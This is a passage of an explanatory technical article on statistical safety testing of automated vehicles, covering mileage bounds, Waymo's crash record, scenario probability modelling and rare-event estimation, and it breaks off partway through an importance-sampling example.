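# Testing safety-critical AI: weighting scenarios by probability and searching for the worst case

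## What is tested, and why operating experience alone is not enough

An automated car, an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer or an AI agent will meet situations that its makers never saw. Safety testing is meant to show beforehand how often these will end badly and how severe the results will be. Testers can sample situations in proportion to how often the system will meet them in use and count the failures, or they can search for situations that make it fail, whether common or rare. Software engineers have long done both, and call the first operational testing and the second directed (or debug) testing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to automated vehicles.

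### A car cuts in

Suppose an automated vehicle is travelling along a motorway at 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, and a car from the next lane moves in ahead of it. The hardware and software that do the driving are the *system under test*. Testers usually treat this system as a black box, which means they arrange the traffic and watch what the vehicle does without using information about the system's internal workings. The vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its makers designed it to work in. This might include dry motorways at up to 70 mph but exclude snow, in which case testers leave snow out of their assessment and the operator has to keep the vehicle off the road when it snows.

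A *functional scenario* describes a situation in plain words, such as "a car cuts in ahead". A *logical scenario* gives each quantity in that situation a range, such as a gap of 5 to 60 metres, a speed of 15 to 30 metres per second for the other car, and a lane change lasting 2 to 6 seconds. A *concrete scenario* sets one value for each quantity, so a simulator or a crew on a test track can run it. Zhao and colleagues list one more level, the *abstract scenario*, which puts the plain words into machine-readable form before anyone sets the ranges. From here on, "scenario" alone means a concrete scenario, which is a complete set of conditions, including what everybody else on the road does. Nobody can run every scenario, because even ten quantities with ten values each make ten billion combinations.

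Testers score each run with a *safety measure*, f, which is lower for more dangerous runs. A common choice is the minimum time to collision, which is the smallest value during the run of the gap divided by the closing speed. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second, takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, while the other car holds its speed. If the other car arrives 20 metres ahead at 25 metres per second, the time to collision never drops below 3.5 seconds. If it arrives 10 metres ahead at 20 metres per second, the gap is only 5 metres when braking starts, and the vehicle needs a gap of more than 8 metres to slow to the other car's speed in time. It hits the other car, so f is zero.

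The tester also sets a threshold, γ, and a scenario x counts as a failure if f(x) ≤ γ. Setting γ to zero counts only collisions, while raising it to one second adds near misses, so a failure rate computed with one threshold can't be used for the other.

Two questions can now be put exactly. *How often will the system fail?* That needs a probability distribution over scenarios, the *base distribution* P₀, which describes how often each comes up in real operation (where anyone gets such a distribution is a problem of its own). The failure probability is the weight that P₀ gives to the failing set:

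p = P₀( f(X) ≤ γ )

Zhao and colleagues use "probability of failure per scenario" for the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn from a given distribution. Showing that the system can be made to fail requires no distribution, because a single scenario x with f(x) ≤ γ is enough.

Regulators and passengers want to know the *residual risk*, which is the frequency and severity of the harm to expect in operation after testing and repair. Severity matters because a one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian is a much greater risk than a one-in-a-million chance of scraping a bumper. Crash statisticians therefore compute a separate rate for each severity, and the same mileage can be enough to estimate one rate but far too little to estimate another.

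### What a clean record proves

The plainest way to learn p is to put the system to work and wait. Let it meet n scenarios, drawn independently from P₀, with the same p each time. The chance that it gets through all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. How large could p be before a clean run became a surprise? Take a surprise to be anything with a chance below 5%, and the borderline is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

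For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 3/n. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% it becomes 0.7. 95% confidence means that a system with a failure probability above 3/n would fail at least once in n trials at least 95% of the time. The probability that this particular system meets the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

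Supporting a claim of one failure in a million trials takes three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number required rises to about 4.7 million, and if two occur, it rises to 6.3 million.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, applied this to driving, with one mile as the trial and American drivers as the benchmark. Those drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to do that. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had covered about 1.3 million miles.

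A spotless record is also the cheapest case. Kalra and Paddock went on to ask what it would take to measure the fleet's own death rate to within 20%. For that a tester has to see (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. The miles needed fall steeply as the harm gets more common:

| What the fleet has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
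|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no worse than the human one, from a record with no such event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if it matches the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The blog Driverless Future objected in 2016 that Kalra and Paddock had counted deaths, when the proper unit is the fatal crash, since one crash can kill several people. On the blog's figures (35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes), this correction would raise the 275 million miles to about 300 million. Another correction would lower the figure. A crash usually involves more than one vehicle, about 1.8 on average across police-reported crashes, so a single vehicle's chance per mile of being in one is higher than the number of crashes per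 vehicle mile. Neither correction changes the answer by as much as a factor of two.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes the more technical objection that the bell-curve approximation behind the multi-billion-mile figures is inaccurate when crashes are few, and offers a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection is fair for a system much safer than people. For an 80% improvement, the formula that gave 11 billion miles gives about 177 million, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths would need more. Kalra and Paddock confine the approximation to cases with more than 30 expected failures. Smaller counts require exact bounds like the 3, 4.7 and 6.3 above.

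### The driverless record to June 2026

Google's project is now the robotaxi company Waymo. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is within two per cent of Kalra and Paddock's number. In March Waymo reported driving more than four million miles a week, and at that rate the total has probably passed 350 million since June.

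Waymo's cars now have clearly fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or roughly 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. Crashes in which an airbag went off were also down by 82%. Crashes that seriously injured or killed someone were down by 95%, with around 3 where 58 would be expected from human drivers, a difference too large to be due to chance.

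These figures are Waymo's own, and they depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports and mileage in the same areas, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report. Without that correction, the reduction is still about 74%.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and non-events, and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.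 It had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The underlying paper, *Rise of the machines*, limits its results to the driverless vehicles studied.

That limit matters because Waymo is the only operator in the study that publishes its driverless mileage. The researchers also had crash data for Cruise and Zoox, but without mileage they could not calculate those companies' crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all companies that report crashes, and makes no claims about rates.

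It is still unclear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. If nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, the 3/n bound for 271.3 million miles would support a claim of at most 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate of 1.09. But there appears to have been at least one death. Humanoid Liability, an unsigned web tracker and so a weak source, lists a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a car going about 95 mph hit stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo at a red light, and a man died. This crash counts because the human benchmark includes every crash, regardless of fault. With one such event, the bound rises to 1.75. A fleet with exactly the national average death rate would have one death or none over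 that distance about 20% of the time.

The national average is a poor benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways. Later deaths will also need to be checked by place and date before anyone adds them to the count. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports a death in August, when a car struck a man in Dallas and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. That death falls outside the comparison, because Dallas is not one of its five areas and August is after its cut-off.

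Small samples also limit what results from a single city can show. Waymo calculated that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with a serious or fatal injury over the first 5.4 million miles it drove in Atlanta. Waymo had none, but a driver no better than average would also have had none about three times in ten.

The comparison also covers only surface streets. On 17 November 2026, Waymo had to take its cars off California's freeways after what it called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). No number of safe miles on city streets could have ruled out such problems there, because a failure probability depends on both the system and the distribution of scenarios, and a freeway with roadworks is a different distribution.

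The derivation of 3/n assumed one fixed p, but the 271.3 million miles pool every software release since driverless service began. Suppose a release drives four million miles a week for ten weeks without a death. Those miles alone would bound its death rate at 7.5 per 100 million miles, seven times the human figure. Counting the older miles as well requires an argument that the new release is at least as safe as its predecessors, and the mileage itself can't provide that argument. Waymo decides whether a release is fit for the road through a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence, and uses the crash record as a check afterward.

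### Failure rates beyond the reach of testing

The difficulty is older than automated cars. Civil aircraft must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* why such a strict limit is reasonable. Even at that rate, a thousand aircraft flying for thirty years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

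In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test for failure rates this low. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. Seeing one failure would therefore take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

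Matching the death rate of human drivers is a much less demanding target. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles comes to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 270 times the aircraft limit. A large robotaxi fleet can therefore come close to driving enough miles to judge its death rate against that target, though only years after carrying its first passengers. An aircraft computer can't come close to the operating hours it would need before it enters service.

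Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether testers could shorten the wait by repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, removing six bugs had cut the chance of failure per input from 0.98 to 0.0008, and the logarithm of that chance fell roughly along a straight line. Extending the line, they estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years. Progress generally slows in this way because faults that show up often are caught early, leaving those that hardly ever show up. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in the testing of a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the testing needed to reach a given average time between failures had taken 22 times as long as that average. After 130 failures, it had taken 70 times as long.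 They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, a possibility that most models of reliability improvement leave out.

They assume an observer who starts with a particular kind of ignorance about the system's failure rate. Their central result is that, after the system has run for a time t₀ without failure, its probability of surviving a further time t is t₀/(t + t₀). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of lasting another 10⁹ hours, it must already have run for 10⁹ hours without failure.

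Engineers know how they built a system, and an observer who already had good grounds for trusting it would need far less testing. But Littlewood and Strigini find that someone who wants even odds that a system will run for 10⁶ hours without failing, and will test it for only 10³, must in effect believe in the 10⁶ before the test begins. A good development process is some evidence for that belief, but by their formula, an observer who starts out ignorant and sees ten successes from ten projects should still give the eleventh a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Formal proofs are also evidence, but a proof is about a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description can be wrong. Combining all the evidence helps somewhat, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

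Butler and Finelli allow that testing can sometimes run faster than operation. If a system takes in a new input only once a day, and testers can check its response in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 1.3. They saw little use in this for flight control, where inputs arrive ten times a second or faster. For driving, a simulator can skip the uneventful hours between one cut-in and the next, and rare-event algorithms can save more time by drawing dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. The correction needs P₀, though, because a count of failures among hand-picked scenarios can't be converted into a failure rate without knowing how often each scenario occurs on the road.

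## The base distribution: giving scenarios their probabilities

Estimating a failure rate from simulation requires first building the base distribution, P₀, because a simulator contains only the traffic that somebody has put into it. A fleet on public roads meets real traffic, so its crash rate can be measured without such a model. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) argues for building P₀ and calls its approach a *risk-based framework*.

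They estimate the failure probability p = P₀( f(X) ≤ γ ), where X covers the starting positions and speeds of all the cars and how the other drivers behave, and f is the minimum time to collision. In 1.3 million simulated runs of one driving system, the time to collision, measured from the centre of the car, fell to 0.14 seconds or less in about 12 runs per million and 0.20 seconds or less in about 1,860. Raising the threshold γ by 0.06 seconds multiplied the failure probability by about 150.

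### Proving correctness or estimating risk

The alternative is *formal verification*, in which engineers write down a requirement and prove mathematically that the system, as they have described it, can never violate it. O'Kelly and colleagues think this can't work for a whole car. Other drivers can cause crashes that no car could avoid, so the requirement has to exempt crashes for which the car is not to blame. They argue that nobody can write a rule for assigning blame that is complete, consistent and free of personal judgement. They conclude that testers should instead score how dangerous each run was, without assigning blame, and work out how often dangerous runs occur.

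Other drivers can cause crashes that a car cannot avoid. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) gives the example of a car surrounded by other vehicles, which has nowhere to go if they close in. But a car has some influence over whether it gets into such a position. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that fewer drivers will cut in on a car that doesn't linger in their blind spots. This favours the risk-based approach, because the failure probability for whole drives is lower for a car that avoids dangerous positions, while a test that starts with the cut-in under way can't detect the difference.

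The claim about blame is only partly right. O'Kelly and colleagues imagine a car that runs a red light to avoid an out-of-control truck. Whether that was correct depends on whom it endangered and on whether the requirement forbids it outright. But *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) does set out a formal rule. Each driver must make a "proper response" to a dangerous situation, such as braking to a halt, and a driver who doesn't is responsible for the crash. If everyone can see everyone else, any collision between two cars has at least one responsible party. This guarantee no longer holds when something blocks the view. Suppose a red car hides a blue car from a yellow one, the red car fails to respond properly to the blue car, and the yellow car then hits the blue car. The yellow car's driver followed the rules, and the red car's driver broke them but wasn't in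 the collision.

Carmakers and regulators assign blame anyway. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW won approval for its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper leaves out crashes that other people cause through misconduct and the system can't prevent. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft of a wider UN regulation required at least the level of a "competent and careful human driver". Governments adopted that regulation in June 2026. But applying these standards also requires probabilities. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based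 Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes using statistics on how often scenarios occur to decide which collisions are foreseeable.

Estimating risk also requires judgement. A car that runs a red light without coming close to anyone can score well on minimum time to collision, even though it broke the law. A failure probability also includes crashes that no driver could have avoided, so testers need to compare it with a benchmark such as a human driver in the same traffic, not with zero. O'Kelly and colleagues concede that proof has the advantage that a verified component is still evidence of safety if real traffic differs from P₀. Their argument succeeds against the demand for a proof that the whole car is safe. A rule for assigning blame that works in most cases still helps engineers decide what to repair.

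### From failures to expected harm

To allow for severity, which a failure probability ignores, testers replace the yes-or-no question with a function h(x), the harm that results from scenario x, and average it over P₀:

expected harm = E[ h(X) ], with X drawn from P₀.

Setting h to 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else gives p again. Putting all harm on one scale requires deciding how many broken legs equal a death. Werling and colleagues avoid this by setting separate limits for light injury or worse, severe injury or worse, and death. The system must beat human drivers by a safety factor on each, so a maker can't make up for too many deaths by causing fewer light injuries. In their worked example, with illustrative figures, a billion hours of human driving produce 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, a combined rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With a safety factor of two, the system's rate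 of severe injury or worse would have to be below 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

### Adding up the scenarios

Testers rarely estimate P₀ in one piece. They divide the operational design domain into logical scenarios S₁, S₂, … that don't overlap and together cover everything, and then add up:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Here wᵢ = P₀(Sᵢ) is the *exposure*, the share of encounters that belong to logical scenario Sᵢ, and pᵢ is the probability of failure in such an encounter. Multiplying each term by the harm per failure gives expected harm. Op den Camp and de Gelder propose estimating risk this way. The table shows the calculation for a car on a motorway, using invented numbers.

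| Logical scenario | Exposure | Failures per encounter | Failures per billion encounters | Serious injuries per failure | Serious injuries per billion encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows | 89.99% | 1 in 10 million | 90 | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| Car cuts in | 10% | 1 in 500,000 | 200 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Pedestrian on the carriageway | 0.01% | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 |
| All | 100% | | 390 | | 92 |

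Pedestrians account for one encounter in ten thousand, but a quarter of the failures and 87% of the serious injuries. A tester who knew only the overall rate of 390 per billion would not know that the car hits one pedestrian in every thousand it meets. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, make this objection to safety cases that use a single failure rate. They tested software that detects people in road scenes. By estimating its reliability separately for each combination of conditions, they found weak spots that a pooled estimate had hidden.

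The total is also sensitive to errors in small exposures. If pedestrians actually made up 0.1% of encounters, the total would rise from 92 to about 810 serious injuries per billion, even though the car would be no worse at avoiding pedestrians.

Werling and colleagues break each term down further. For a brief event such as a cut-in, they multiply the number of such events per hour by the chance that the system reacts wrongly, the chance that this leads to a collision, and the chance that the collision injures someone. For a lasting situation, such as following a truck, they start with the share of driving time it takes up and the number of wrong reactions per hour.

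Multiplying averages in this way gives the wrong probability when two of the factors depend on the same thing. Suppose it rains a tenth of the time. In dry weather a car brakes late in 1 cut-in out of 100,000, and 1% of those cases end in a crash. In rain it brakes late in 1 out of 1,000, and half of those cases end in a crash. The true crash probability per cut-in is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵. Averaging each factor over the weather first and then multiplying gives 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, about an eighth of that. To address this, Werling and colleagues propose using cautious estimates or splitting the scenario, in this example into wet and dry. A similar error can arise when the factors come from different data. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), such a product is valid only if the data sets are shown to be equivalent or the conditional probability is shown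 not to depend on the system.

A maker can also lower the risk by shrinking the operational design domain. Werling and colleagues give the example of a traffic-jam system that switches off in rain and before roadworks. They warn that a smaller domain may make the human benchmark harder to beat, because people also crash less in easy conditions.

### Where the probabilities come from

The main source for exposures is *naturalistic driving data*, recordings of people on their everyday journeys. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* describes a database of 33 million miles, from which a team drew about 300,000 short segments covering 31,000 miles. The team weighted dangerous moments differently from everyday driving. This makes sense because serious crashes are rare. At the human rate Waymo uses for its cities, 3.77 injury crashes per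 million miles, the expected number of injury crashes is about 0.1 in a simple random sample of 31,000 miles and about 120 in the whole database. At the national fatality rate, the expected number of deaths in the whole database is less than 0.5.

Crash records fill this gap, but they don't show how often people came through the same situation safely. BMW's framework therefore uses data from customer fleets to estimate how often scenarios occur, calculation or simulation to estimate the chance of a collision, and accident statistics with crash simulations to estimate injuries.

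Where data are missing, engineers ask experts. Nuclear engineers have long done this. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites an American reactor study that used formal interviews to obtain probability distributions for quantities that nobody had measured well enough. Experts also suggest scenarios that no one has recorded. European projects are linking scenario databases, which usually cover one region or country each, so that testers can search them all at once.

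These sources give frequencies, but a simulator also needs drivers who do something at every moment. For this, researchers train models on recorded traffic.

### Building P₀ from a motorway in California

O'Kelly and colleagues used NGSIM, a public set of traffic data that the US Department of Transportation extracted from video. They simulated about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with the system under test and five other cars. Their P₀ describes where the cars start and how the other five drive.

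They assumed the starting conditions. Each car starts between 80 and 120 metres along the road, within 25 centimetres of the centre of its lane, pointing within 3.6 degrees of straight ahead, and travelling at 10 to 20 metres per second. Within each range, the probability follows a Beta(2,2) distribution, a symmetrical hump that falls to zero at both ends.

The driving comes from *imitation learning*. The simplest version trains a neural network to predict what a human driver did in each recorded situation. Such a network does badly in situations outside the recordings, and its own small errors soon lead it into them. O'Kelly and colleagues instead used *generative adversarial imitation learning*, which trains two networks against each other. The generator drives in simulation. The discriminator receives a situation and an action, and estimates the probability that the pair came from real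 data. The generator's reward rises with that probability, so it learns to drive in ways that the discriminator can't distinguish from human driving. Driving in simulation also gives it practice in situations that the recordings lack.

One trained generator gives only one style of driving, so they trained several and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the 404 weights in the last layer. They had fewer generators than weights, which is too little data for an ordinary estimate of how the weights vary together, so they used the graphical lasso, a statistical method that sets many of the relationships to zero. Each run draws one set of weights, which all five cars share. Sampling from this P₀ with the method explained in the next section produced dangerous runs 2 to 20 times as often as plain sampling.

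Earlier researchers had found that driver models trained this way on NGSIM resemble real drivers in their speeds, lane changes, hard braking and collisions. The weak point is the variation among the models, which partly reflects chance in training and may not match the differences between cautious and reckless drivers.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Liu and colleagues model each driver's next action u as a random choice that depends on the current state s, meaning the positions, speeds and headings of the vehicles. The probability of a whole drive is the probability of its starting state times the probabilities of all the actions that follow:

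P₀(x) = P(s₀) · P(u₀ | s₀) · P(u₁ | s₁) · …

Crashes are rare in ordinary driving data, so a model of normal driving can easily get the crash rate wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore add human error. At each time step, a simulated driver has some chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjust the probabilities of the different errors so that each type of crash happens about as often as in real statistics. Crash rates rise in proportion to errors only over small changes, so each adjustment can at most halve or double a probability before they run the simulation again. The resulting P₀ has realistic numbers of crashes between human drivers. However, different combinations of errors could produce the same numbers, and some combinations might be much harder for an automated car to handle.

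*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in traffic generated by such a model and estimated 4.16 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. That is more than 2,000 times the rate it gives for human drivers. If overly dangerous simulated traffic had made the estimate ten times too high, Autoware would still crash over 200 times as often as people. A rough P₀ is therefore good enough to reject a system this unsafe. For a system close to the human level, an error of even a factor of two in P₀ could change whether it is accepted or rejected.

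Matching real crashes is a more modest aim than matching real traffic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, which generates crashes whose mix of types resembles that of real crashes. This helps testers choose realistic crash scenarios, but it can't alone give a failure rate because the mix doesn't show how often crashes happen. Automated cars may also crash in situations that people handle easily, which human crash records underrepresent.

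### What happens when P₀ is wrong

O'Kelly and colleagues write that the failure probability is meaningful only insofar as P₀ can be estimated. The tails, which cover extreme braking, speeding and swerving, are the hardest part to estimate because they have the least data.

Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, worked out when a lack of extreme values in the data ruins an estimate. They asked how cutting off the top of each input's distribution changes the probability that the sum of many independent random inputs is very high. An analyst in effect makes this cut by relying on data that contain no larger values. With light tails, such as those of the normal distribution, a very high sum usually comes from many inputs that are each somewhat high, so the cut has little effect unless it is severe. With heavy tails, a very high sum usually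 comes from one or a few enormous inputs, and the cut can remove nearly all of the probability. In that case, resampling the data, a common way to put error bars on an estimate, vastly understated the uncertainty, even when the number of observations approached one divided by the probability being estimated. Fitting a standard extreme-value curve to the tail helped somewhat but could introduce bias.

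Something similar probably holds for a drive, although a drive is not a sum of independent numbers. A crash can happen because several drivers each follow a little too closely, or because one driver arrives at 95 mph, as in the fatal San Francisco crash of January 2025. The P₀ for Interstate 80 allows for close following, but no car in it starts faster than 20 metres per second, about 45 mph.

The best reply is that testers can estimate the parts of a rare event separately. In the table above, a failure involving a pedestrian happens once in ten million encounters, which is the product of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Testers can estimate the exposure from fleet data and the failure probability from staged or simulated encounters. This works for rare combinations of familiar elements, but not for behaviour so extreme that nobody has recorded it. For such behaviour, Huang and colleagues can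 offer only an estimate of how heavy the tail is, which analysts can use to judge when they need more data.

Another objection is that other drivers react to the car. In a replay of recorded traffic, the driver behind won't brake when the automated car does, so some of the resulting crashes will be artificial. Models like those of O'Kelly and Liu solve part of this problem by assigning probabilities to how drivers respond rather than to fixed paths, so the same P₀ can be used to test any system. But these models can't provide evidence of how people treat driverless cars in particular. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that NGSIM contains no encounters with driverless cars, so their model assumes that people respond to them as they do to each other.

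Traffic also changes over time. If only the exposures shift, the tester can update the total with the partition formula, without new tests. For example, if cut-ins double from 10% to 20% of encounters and cars slowing ahead fall by the same 10 percentage points, the total in the table rises from 390 to 580 per billion. If cut-ins become more aggressive, the tester has to estimate their failure probability again. Data from early robotaxi services need particular care because, as Feng Guo of Virginia Tech notes, companies choose safe environments for their first deployments.

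The most serious objection concerns events that the model leaves out altogether. They have probability zero, and no amount of sampling or reweighting will bring them back. Suppose such events make up a share ε of real encounters. Then

true failure probability = (1 − ε) · p(model) + ε · p(missing).

If a fraction ε of encounters falls outside the model and the system fails in all of them, the true failure probability can exceed the model's by almost ε. Someone who claims one failure in ten million encounters therefore has to show either that fewer than one encounter in ten million falls outside the model, or that the system copes with most of those that do. By the 3/n rule, records alone could establish that so few fall outside only after 30 million encounters in which none did.

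Werling and colleagues say they know of no method that can guarantee a complete list of hazards. To make omissions less likely, they list hazards by what happens rather than why. "Brakes too little behind a slower car" is a single entry, whether the cause is rain, a sensor error or a software bug. BMW also monitors the fleet for departures from the model and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road. Herd and colleagues reserve some probability for conditions that they have listed but not yet seen. With their formula, snow can still have a probability of 1 in 1,000 after 998 observations of clear weather and none of snow, but only if someone has listed it.

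Testers can also calculate the failure probability for a set of distributions near P₀, which a later section covers. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that sampling from a flawed P₀ can still turn up dangerous scenarios. However, the tester then has a list of failures without a trustworthy failure rate.

### What the records leave out

Records that lack detail can be as misleading as missing data. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor that either lets a car's plan go ahead or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and some records show that it failed but not in which way. They used *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which an assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs.

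Distinguishing the two kinds of failure in the records makes no difference until the monitor fails, but after one failure it can make an enormous difference. In their example, the failure comes after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who ignores the kind of failure then needs roughly 10 billion further successes to regain 95% confidence, while one who takes it into account needs about 10 trillion. If the earlier evidence leaves open the possibility that one kind of failure never happens, no number of further successes is enough.

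These are worst cases. The "fidelity" in the paper's title refers to labels on failures, not to how well P₀ matches real traffic. When the labels are missing, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible split between the two kinds of failure and using the lowest figure. The main analysis assumes that P₀ is stable, so its results apply only between major changes to the software or the surroundings.

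In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi checked realism more directly by comparing 1,049 simulated collisions from DeepScenario, a public data set, with 282 real collisions of automated vehicles in California. It was raining in 49% of the simulated collisions and 5% of the real ones. Rear-end collisions made up 41% of the simulated set and 63% of the real one. Collisions with pedestrians made up 10% of the simulated set and 0.4% of the real one.

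DeepScenario searched for collisions and gave rain and sunshine equal shares, without trying to model P₀. The comparison therefore can't show that attempts to model P₀ fail, but it does show how wrong a tester would be to treat frequencies in search results as real ones. The real collisions don't directly measure risk either. It rained on 19% of days in San Francisco in 2023, yet only 5% of the collisions happened in rain. Automated cars might cope well with rain, or companies might have tested less in it, and the collision reports don't include the mileage needed to settle the question.

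If testers knew the true exposures and had drawn the scenarios at random within each kind of weather, they could correct the excess of rain by giving each rainy run less weight. Reweighting could not correct for fog, dusk or roadworks, because all three appear in the California reports but DeepScenario contains no collisions in any of them.

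## Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Given a base distribution P₀ and a simulator, the simplest way to estimate the failure probability p is *plain Monte Carlo* sampling. The tester draws N scenarios from P₀, runs each one, and divides the number of failures by N. This works for any system and doesn't require guessing where the failures lie, but it is very slow when failures are rare. Other methods need far fewer runs, though they can miss a whole class of failures without any sign of it.

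### The cost of plain sampling

Score each run as 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the average of N independent scores has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For a rare failure, what matters is the size of this error compared with p. An error of 0.0001 is tiny if p is 0.1 and enormous if p is 0.00001. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

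e = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np), so N ≈ 1/(p e²).

In N runs that each fail with probability p, the expected number of failures is Np. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however small p is. If p is 0.00001, that means about ten million runs, or more than three years of driving at ten seconds per run. The simulator that O'Kelly and colleagues built runs up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, so testing each new release of the software would take one processor about 39 days at best.

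### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a different distribution, the proposal q, which produces dangerous scenarios more often than P₀ does. To correct for this, the tester multiplies and divides by q inside the integral that defines p:

p = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} p₀(x) dx = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} · [p₀(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx

Here p₀ is the density of P₀, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ratio w(x) = p₀(x)/q(x) is the *weight* of scenario x. The estimate is the average weight over N runs drawn from q, with safe runs counted as zero. If q produces a failing scenario a thousand times as often as P₀, each occurrence counts for a thousandth. The estimate is right on average for any q that can produce every failing scenario that P₀ can. The error of a single estimate depends on how well q fits the failures.

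The ideal proposal draws only failing scenarios, in proportion to their real frequency. Its density is q*(x) = p₀(x)/p where the system fails and zero elsewhere. Every weight is then p, so a single run gives the right answer. Nobody can use this proposal, because its formula contains p, the failure probability that the tester wants to find.

Suppose that a single number X describes each scenario, such as how hard the car ahead brakes, in standard deviations from the average. X follows the standard normal distribution, and the system fails if X ≥ 4.5. The failure probability is then about 3.4 in a million, and plain sampling needs about 29 million runs for a 10% error. Now take as the proposal a normal distribution with the same spread, centred at 4.5. About half of its runs fail, and the weight is

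w(x) = e^(10.125 − 4.5x),

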